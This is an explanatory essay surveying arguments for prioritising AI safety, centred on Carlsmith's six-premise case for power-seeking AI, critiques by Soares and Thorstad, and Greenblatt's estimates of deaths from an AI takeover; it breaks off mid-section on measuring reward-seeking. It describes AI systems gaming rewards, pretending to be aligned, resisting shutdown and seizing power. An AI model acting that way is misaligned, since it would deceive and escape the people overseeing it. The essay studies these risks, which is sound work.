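# Arguments for prioritising AI safety: existential risk and societal disruption

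## The two reasons and the terms they use

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers study how to train AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Others test what the systems can do, or design laws and institutions to govern them. People who want governments, companies and donors to prioritise the field mostly give one of two reasons, and many give both.

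The first reason is loss of control. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend, could gain lasting control over humanity's future (an AI takeover) or kill everyone. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI system. They train it on data, adjusting its trillions of internal numbers towards outputs they like. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* (2026), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that a system that always tells the truth and one that tells its examiners what they want to hear can earn the same reward in training. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, makes a related point using chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's.

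The second reason is that even obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its operators intend, could change work, power and public life faster than societies can adapt. Anthropic gave this reason alongside the first, citing effects on employment, the wider economy and the balance of power within and between nations. Qureshi (2026) gives a longer version of the argument in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*: AI replaces human labour in the most valuable fields, this transforms society as farming and industry once did, and this time the change may take decades or less. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which is building this technology, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he doubts that existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

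AI advanced considerably during 2026. In February, Qureshi wrote that AI systems could not reliably do most work that takes days. Her mathematical examples were gold-medal results at a school olympiad and a contest in which many attempts by 30 top mathematicians to stump OpenAI's o4 mini failed, and the model solved one PhD-level question in about ten minutes. Now, in December, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents, alone or in large teams. AI has solved some famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the leading laboratories' code. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such feedback loops, in which AI helps with the research that improves AI, could make the change especially fast.

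Either reason can hold without the other. In the table below, a "prepared" society is one that can absorb large, fast changes to work, power and public knowledge.

| | Society prepared | Society unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| AI misaligned | Only the first reason holds: incomes and elections survive the change, but AI systems with unintended goals could still take control | Both reasons hold |
| AI obedient | Neither reason holds | Only the second reason holds: AI follows instructions while jobs vanish or a few people gather power |

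In 2023, Anthropic described the lower right-hand cell as part of its "optimistic" scenario, in which existing training methods are already largely sufficient for alignment and the main remaining dangers are misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. 80,000 Hours considers the same case by supposing that researchers have completely solved alignment. One person controlling an obedient AI army would not need large numbers of soldiers to stay loyal, as dictators do today.

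Misalignment and unpreparedness are logically independent, but they are probably correlated, which makes it more likely that both reasons hold. Anthropic expects disruption to make careful development harder. Qureshi points out that AI systems are more likely to gain the resources to disempower people once companies and governments have given them crucial roles in the economy.

### Extinction, disempowerment and disruption

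Extinction is the easiest of the terms to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes it to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The paper adds that an argument that extinction could happen has to explain more than how a disaster starts, because people live in scattered places under different conditions and some might adapt.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) adopts this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of humanity. The difference could matter for AI. If machines counted as intelligent life, a world in which they had replaced every human might not be extinction under Bostrom's definition, and whether it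 was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the machines' future was desirable. Under Ord's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe whatever the machines went on to do.

Both definitions depend mostly on permanence. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers. That would be the worst event in history, but it would not be existential. A bad political order could be existential with far fewer deaths if it reached lock-in, meaning that it would persist for a very long time once it had begun.

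Disempowerment means a lasting loss of people's ability to influence their own future. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as existential only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Delegating decisions to machines does not by itself meet this standard, since people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the option of replacing them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

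Suppose governments and firms hand over one function after another to AI systems, which run things well, and people live long, comfortable lives. Eventually nothing important depends on human cooperation any more, so no vote, strike or court ruling can change what happens, and nobody can find a way back. This is an existential catastrophe by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, even if it kills no one.

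Societal disruption means large, fast changes that AI causes in work, income, power or public knowledge, whether or not they are permanent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) contains plans for the United States at roughly 5% unemployment, at 10%, and at an unprecedented level. Unemployment of 10% would mean hardship for millions of families, but it would not be existential, because a country can recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that affect about a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, and includes unemployment severe enough to destabilise whole economies in that category.

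Anyone who argues from the second reason can therefore claim either that disruption is bad enough to deserve priority even if societies recover, or that some disruptions would become permanent. The first claim is easier to support with evidence. The second requires explaining why societies would fail to recover.

### Deliberate misuse

An attack with a pathogen designed using AI does not fit well under either reason. The AI does what the attacker asks, so misalignment is not the cause, and Qureshi notes that the attack can come long before AI has transformed the economy. Grey and Segerie therefore sort AI risks by where the responsibility lies. Misuse is the fault of people who intend harm, misalignment originates in the AI system itself, and what they call systemic risk emerges from many actors and systems without anyone intending it.

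People in both camps cite misuse. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a letter calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and 80,000 Hours lists misuse among their concerns. 80,000 Hours also reports tests in which recent models would have been helpful to a non-specialist trying to build a biological weapon. In the other camp, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write about an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Preparing despite uncertainty* summarises their list of the challenges this would bring, which includes destructive technologies, power concentration and lock-in.

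Misuse is best kept as a third route because its remedies differ. Better alignment would help a developer build a model that refuses a stranger's request for a weapon, but it would not stop an operator who wanted the weapon, and it might make the model more reliable at helping that operator.

### What "priority" means

A danger can be enormous and still be a poor choice for the next researcher or the next million dollars. To compare problems, many people in this debate use three measures. Scale is how much good would come of solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars the problem has already. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the three in a form that multiplies:

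good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel and leave the quantity on the left.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, and that only tens work directly on preventing power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. This example takes the second figure as 50 and assumes, with invented numbers, that solving alignment would remove 10 percentage points of existential risk, that solving power concentration would remove 2, and that doubling the number of people working on either problem would solve 1% of it. One extra person would then remove 10 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001 of a percentage point by working on alignment, and 2 × 0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0004 by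 working on power concentration. The extra person reduces risk four times as much by working on the smaller problem, because so few people already work on it.

Suppose that a doubling would solve only 0.1% of the power problem. The power problem's figure would then fall to 0.00004, and alignment's would be two and a half times as large. Nobody can measure in advance how much of a problem a doubling would solve, and 80,000 Hours says that this is usually the hardest of the three inputs to score.

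The headcounts are also less certain than they look. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from a total of 400 in 2022. Qureshi puts the number working on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand. Alignment looks less neglected when measured by spending. 80,000 Hours estimates that $1 billion a year goes to alignment and control, which its scoring scale treats as equivalent to 10,000 staff, ten times its headcount. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, and "power concentration" is narrower than "alignment and control". The direct headcount for the second reason leaves out labour ministries, competition authorities and trade unions, which work on some of the same problems under other names. The method lets scorers account for this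 indirect effort by lowering the tractability score, but they may forget to do so.

People disagree about what AI safety is, and this affects how the reasons are counted. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They say many researchers would accept that definition if asked, but talk as though the field were only about catastrophes from future systems and treat bias, privacy and private concentrations of power as peripheral. The second reason clearly supports AI safety on the broad definition, but on the narrow one much of it supports work that goes by another name.

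### Ngo's six arguments

Grouping the arguments into two reasons is a simplification. The AI researcher Richard Ngo separated six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, which he wrote after a conference in 2019. He had previously taken them for facets of one idea, but a person can believe any of them without the rest. He ordered them roughly from the most specific to the most general, and did not necessarily endorse them.

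| Argument | What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | A superintelligent AI pursues one goal to the limit, and the goal leaves out most of what people value | First reason |
| Target loading | People know what they want but cannot make an AI that tries to do it | First reason |
| Prosaic alignment | AI built without any new insight into intelligence comes to run the economy, and people lose the ability to correct it | First reason, by an economic path |
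| Human safety | AI faithfully carries out the values of people whom nobody should trust with absolute power | Second reason |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use obedient AI for weapons, tyranny or reckless projects | Misuse, partly second reason |
| Large impacts | AI changes the world enormously, in ways nobody can yet specify | Both |

The founding argument, which Ngo credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, was about maximisers. On this argument, a superintelligent AI will act as if it were maximising some quantity, but nobody can write down a quantity that captures human values. Maximising anything else would lead the AI to seize control as a means to its end, and it would improve too quickly for anyone to notice the error and fix it. Every step has to hold, but by 2019 Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah had disputed the relevance of maximising, and Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano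 had disputed the sudden jump in ability.

The prosaic alignment argument, which Ngo takes from Christiano, is harder to classify. In it, AI systems end up controlling the future without giving priority to human values, which puts it under the first reason. But this happens through market competition, in which firms and nations that slow down to align their systems lose to those that do not. That is close to what people who give the second reason fear.

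The human safety problem, which Ngo associates with Wei Dai, would remain even if alignment succeeded. Even a very altruistic person might not keep acceptable values when faced with absolute power and an immensely long future. A committee would be steadier than one ruler, but Ngo doubts that any known institution, including democracy, is robust over millennia.

The claim that AI will have large impacts has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, advanced AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the Industrial Revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. In the strong version, it will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and the most intelligent one will end up in control unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it. The strong version belongs with the first reason, while the weak one is compatible with either.

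Ngo was uneasy about having found so many arguments for one conclusion. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, this is a warning sign of motivated thinking, though he called it weak evidence. He countered with a comparison he credits to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, campaigners might have feared deliberate use, an accident, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and they would have been right to worry even though their reasons differed.

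### Specific and general arguments

The order of Ngo's list matters for how one argues against it. A specific argument depends on a particular kind of AI failing in a particular way with a particular result, while a general argument depends only on AI having a very large effect that people can influence. Each added detail could turn out to be false, so the general argument is more likely to be sound. It also withstands objections that defeat the specific one. For example, showing that AI will not improve in a sudden leap weakens the argument about maximisers but does not affect the weak version of large impacts.

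This has two drawbacks for general arguments, one of which concerns tractability. Ngo reports Ben Garfinkel's point that an enormous effect is no reason to act unless there are feasible ways to improve it, and that there may have been none in the case of the Industrial Revolution. Ngo guesses that AI will be easier to steer, because the transition will be quicker and power will be more concentrated during it.

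A general argument also gives very little guidance on what to do. A person persuaded that AI will matter as much as steam power has no particular reason yet to study how models learn from human feedback rather than campaign against AI in weapons. Justifying the feedback research takes a further, specific argument that misalignment is a likely way for things to go wrong.

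## The argument that misaligned AI could take control from humanity

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out the case for expecting loss of control in six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but is not an APS system because it models only the game of Go.

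### The six premises

The first premise is that APS systems will become possible and affordable to build. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability, drawing on his colleagues' forecasts and surveys of experts. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, cited in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), reject the premise outright and argue that machines will never rule the world. Their position is harder to defend now that AI settles famous open problems in mathematics, although proving theorems is quite different from planning to take power.

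The second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build such systems (80%). Running a company or a laboratory requires planning in a complicated world, so a system that plans well is very valuable. Systems might also learn to plan as a by-product of training for something else. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow systems might do the same work without planning in the relevant sense, a possibility he associates with Eric Drexler. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a task requires. The doubt about narrow systems is now much weaker, since the strongest models work as agents.

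The third premise is that building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a probability of 40%. One reason for doubt is that a developer needs a system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every physically possible one, and has some control over those situations. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might also do much to prevent the problem. In support of the premise, a system could pretend to be better aligned than it is, a possibility Carlsmith later examined in a separate report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). Firms in a race might also deploy a system whose alignment they know is doubtful.

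The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will then seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas (65%). Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and prompt some correction, but he doubted that the least careful developers would hold back.

The fifth premise is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%), which is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back nuclear power, perhaps too far, and a frightening AI accident could likewise lead to bans that look impossible today. Attempts to correct the problem could still fail if AI systems improved too quickly, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years until they had an opportunity to seize power. Thorstad also cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three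 senses of "disempowerment" and argues that many cases would fall well short of catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns 95% to the last premise, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers might deny this because they hold that adding happy people who would otherwise never have existed does not make the world better. Others suggest that whatever replaced humans might be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith rejected the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. For example, a program whose goal is to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

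| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Running product if the first two are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 40% |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 26% |
| 5. This disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
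| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit the premises exactly. Treating the first two premises as settled nearly doubles the result, to 9.9%, but the other four probabilities would probably change too. Carlsmith's probability for the third premise allowed for 50 years of possible progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, the overall estimate goes up, both because researchers will have had only a small part of that time and because there will be several decades before 2070 in which a takeover could happen.

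In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. He had never put much weight on the exact number. Using low and high values for each premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Goals that training did not intend

The third and fourth premises depend on AI systems acquiring goals that their developers did not intend. Carlsmith describes two ways this can happen.

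Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In a boat-racing game, an AI system earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. Another system, which learned grasping from human ratings, placed its hand so that it only appeared to the rater to be holding the object. Faults like these are easy to fix in a game, but the ability that makes a system useful, finding solutions nobody expected, also makes its faults harder to anticipate as it improves.

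Unintended goals can also appear when the reward is exactly right. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, because both goals earn the same reward in training. If it does, it will go to the arrow in a new maze even when the exit is somewhere else. Carlsmith gives human evolution as a larger example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but their descendants want sex and status, and use birth control.

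In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra argues that ordinary AI development would likely end in AI takeover unless developers take precautions aimed specifically at preventing it. Her baseline scenario is a single powerful network that learns many difficult tasks from human feedback.

Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they become large enough to lead to a takeover. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To take over, an AI would have to give little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh that harm. Many of the known examples of such errors come from very simple systems. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked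 whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, a scenario adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

Carlsmith had already answered part of this in 2021. He expected capable systems to understand what people want, since that is part of being capable. The hard part is getting a system to pursue those things for their own sake. GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that it understands what people want, but much weaker evidence about its goals, because a system with other goals and a reason to appear harmless would reply in the same way. Thorstad's point about the breadth of training is harder to dismiss. When a model learns from nearly every field of human knowledge, its training includes far more cases in which the intended goal and its usual marker, like the exit and the arrow, are separate.

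### Why many goals make power useful

Many unintended goals would do limited harm. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. People would suffer, but somebody would notice and fix the fault. The dangerous case is a system that works to prevent the repair. Such a system would differ from nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

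Instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end, connects the two cases. Carlsmith takes five such means from Nick Bostrom, who built on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. A switched-off AI cannot trade shares, cure cancer or find green arrows, so an AI can have a reason to resist being switched off without valuing survival or power for its own sake.

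OpenAI saw a rudimentary version of this behaviour when it trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to take control of the blocks and lock them in place as barriers. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the barriers, the hiders learned to seize the ramp first.

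Carlsmith argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on how much effort it takes to get. This is his answer to the objection that most people never try to conquer anything. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable AI might be able to gain power with little effort, and so have more reason to seek it than most people do.

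Carlsmith also saw ways in which the connection could fail. Training might produce a system that never considers power-seeking plans, even where they would work, but he thought this would be tricky to arrange in a system that understands how useful power would be. Short-term goals would also help, because the benefits of power take time to arrive, but people will want AI to run factories and companies for years at a time.

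### Thorstad on the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad separates three claims that people often merge when discussing instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents will pursue power. He argues that the case for AI takeover needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. To illustrate the gap between the claims, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

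This is a good objection to anyone who treats the usefulness of power as proof that AI systems will pursue it, but it sets a slightly higher bar than Carlsmith's argument requires. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and if firms deploy many different systems, a few that do so could be enough to satisfy it. Whether a few could then disempower everyone is a separate question, and Carlsmith put the probability of that at only 40%.

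Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Thorstad concentrates on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because most later theorems build on it. Turner's model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. The power of a state s is:

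Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over possible reward functions, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the maximum total reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. The factor at the front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could expect to do well whatever its goals turned out to be.

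Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one final outcome, or stay on and settle into either of two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in four. If staying on led to nine possible outcomes instead of two, it would be best in nine-tenths of the orders. Roughly, Turner and colleagues prove that if the possible outcomes of one choice include a relabelled copy of another's, the first choice is optimal at least as often across such reassignments of reward. They conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

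Thorstad first objects that the theorems do little to show that an agent would try to disempower humanity. They bear on whether it would avoid shutdown, which matters once it is already trying. Staying on also helps an agent whose goal is to save the whales. Thorstad adds a point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

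He then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent counts sheep there and can never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, developers have an easy fix. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

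The deepest objection is that what is true of most possible reward functions matters only if training could easily have produced any of them. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street and few ways to help her, but adding more ways to harm her would not make Thorstad more likely to do so. Similarly, an AI that learns values from reasonably good training might have little chance of acquiring bad ones, however many there are.

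Earlier in this work, Turner softened his language in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* because one relationship he had shown was "a bit tautological". He still thought the reasoning behind it, which he had illustrated with tic-tac-toe, made a strong conceptual argument.

Carlsmith's argument also does not need the theorems, because he presents instrumental convergence as an empirical expectation about systems that already have problematic goals. An AI that is trying to make money has no reason to enter Dreamland, however many rooms it contains. The reasoning still works on this reading, but it is no longer general, because its defenders now have to say which goals training produces. Thorstad similarly concludes that no argument for dangerous power-seeking will work without substantial assumptions about how developers build and train the system.

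The risk could depend heavily on the type of AI system. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners, which learn to act like a human demonstrator, would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine taking over the system for its own ends.

### Doom as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think Carlsmith's estimate is far too low. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Several years before the book, Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gave Carlsmith's premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Their product is 69%, which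 Soares thought was still too low, and it rises to 81% if the first premise is certain.

In effect, Soares takes the second and sixth premises for granted and gives much higher probabilities than Carlsmith does to the three in between. His overall probability is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of five.

On the third, he expects a short interval between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He does not expect alignment to be harder than anything people have ever done, but assuming it will be easy enough to finish in that interval sounds to him like assuming that one's code will have no bugs. Teams might also deploy a system that does not look very safe. One team might find its AI drafting plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the drafts stopped. Another might deploy a doubtful system because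 a state already had a copy and was using it more recklessly.

On the fifth, Soares relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks that thinking is the hard part of making a weapon that kills everyone, such as nanomachines that spread unnoticed into every human body. An AI with an internet connection could hire people to do the laboratory work. He also expects the rewards of better thinking to come in jumps, since a design that is 90% worked out is not 90% as deadly. Few AIs would therefore be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so people would get few warnings, and he expects them to waste any they do get. Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that governments would not even stop the research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

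Carlsmith doubts that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. He notes that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and took time to develop the range to cross the Atlantic. He expects researchers to spend years with systems capable enough to teach them about the real problem, so he finds the picture of one irrevocable deployment misleading. He can also imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone contained it, and he cites the reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as precedent. Soares agrees that such an event might change minds but thinks it unlikely, because the AI would have to be dangerous enough to kill millions and still too weak to defeat humanity.

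Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI failures will range from small to large. If they do, people can learn from the smaller ones, and the fifth premise may be false even when the fourth is true. Otherwise, the fourth premise nearly implies the fifth.

### The second-species argument

A much shorter argument, the strong version of the last one on Ngo's list, is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, even though chimpanzees are strong, and that more intelligent AI would control the fate of humans in the same way. This argument keeps Carlsmith's first premise but requires AI to be generally superior to humans rather than skilled at certain tasks. It drops the three premises about incentives, alignment and power-seeking, and replaces the fifth with something like a general law that the most intelligent species ends up in charge.

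Carlsmith calls the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Human dominance may also owe much to culture and technology, since a single person without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He gives most weight to the point that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans can shape the AI they build.

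The short argument leaves out the premises about how well people will use that control. It can therefore persuade someone that building such agents calls for extreme caution, which is how Carlsmith uses it, but it gives no way to tell whether the risk is 5% or 70%.

### Multiplying the premises

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method, which he considers an instance of the "multi-stage fallacy". Splitting any claim into six steps and giving each a moderate-looking 50% yields 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, while three steps yield 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it owed more to the format than to the evidence. Carlsmith had rewritten the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

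Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of three premises independently has an 80% chance of being true in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Each premise is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The real chance that all three are true is 26%, the average of 51.2% in a careless world and 0.8% in a careful one. The estimates differ because the truth of the first premise is evidence of a careless world, which raises the probability of the second to 68%. If the second is also true, the probability of the third rises to about 76%.

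Survival can also be treated as depending on a chain of conditions. In a hypothetical example from Soares, it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related concern that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it might be better to think about reaching a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

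Carlsmith answered that survival does not strictly depend on all three of Soares's conditions, since people might manage with less than 20 years. Some claims do require several things to be true at once, which can make them very unlikely. He thinks the argument for AI catastrophe has about three separate steps, however it is worded: AI arrives, alignment is a serious problem, and people fail to solve it. Soares's objection gives good reason to think that 5% may be too low, but it does not provide another estimate.

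Other readers may doubt that anyone can put a probability on premises this vague. One person might count $1 billion a year of spending as a "strong" incentive, while another might want 50 times as much. "Much harder" and "superficially attractive" are just as vague, and Carlsmith admits that his wording is too imprecise for a prediction market. Two people can therefore give different probabilities while expecting the same future. Something like this may have happened with Soares, who used his own concept of a dangerous AI instead of APS systems and acknowledged that this might explain some of the gap.

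Carlsmith responds that one person can hold the meanings fixed while working through the list, and that the conclusion is clearer than the steps leading to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument with some additional claims, including that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim much more directly than one about strong incentives. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) starts instead from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some way. Superhuman AI has no close precedent, so the answer depends heavily on which cases one picks.

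### What a takeover would mean for people

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts it as death if an AI turns someone into a radically different person without their consent. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative.

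Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. AIs that built on a vast scale might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and everyone would die unless the AIs had some motive to keep people alive. A tiny motive could be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even then, people might be left with no more than a shelter on a ruined Earth.

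AIs that took control might keep humans alive if training left them with a little concern for humans. They might also do it for trade, because aliens they met later could offer them something in return for living humans. More exotically, the AIs might strike a bargain with beings they could never contact, with each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Philosophers call this acausal trade.

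Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least some small motive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

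He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or transform people, and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, since a weaker AI might use something like a pandemic to improve its chances. The total is roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings expected deaths to around half of humanity.

One commenter on the notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that getting a superintelligence to value actual humans, rather than some poor imitation of them, would require so much success at alignment that a takeover would probably not have happened. This is a serious objection to relying on the AIs' own preferences, though Greenblatt's argument requires only slight concern for humans, which partly successful training might produce. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would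 the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt and puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%.

Carlsmith's estimates for his first five premises imply a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have a one in four chance of causing extinction and a one in two chance of killing any given person. Combining the two sets of estimates gives roughly a 1.4% chance of extinction and a 2.7% chance of death for any given person. If Carlsmith's first two premises are certain, the figures are 2.6% and 5.2%. Greenblatt does not think that moderate disagreement about how many people would die should change what most people do, because even the survivors of a takeover would have lost control of their future.

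## What today's AI systems show about the misalignment argument

Carlsmith's examples of unintended goals came from a boat-racing game and a robotic hand. Developers can now study general-purpose agents, and in 2026 some of these broke into the computers of real organisations. The new evidence bears mainly on two of Carlsmith's premises: that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that only look safe, and that some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage. It is almost no help in judging whether such damage could grow into humanity's permanent disempowerment.

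### Models that learn to please their grader

Much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The resulting model might try to do what its developers want, or it might try to get high scores. Both aims can earn the same reward, as with the exit and the green arrow in Carlsmith's mazes.

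Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to pull the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each one further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one habit while the users or developers prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the preferences. In its simplest form, the measure is:

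gap = (rate of the habit when the grader rewards it and the developers oppose it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the developers want it)

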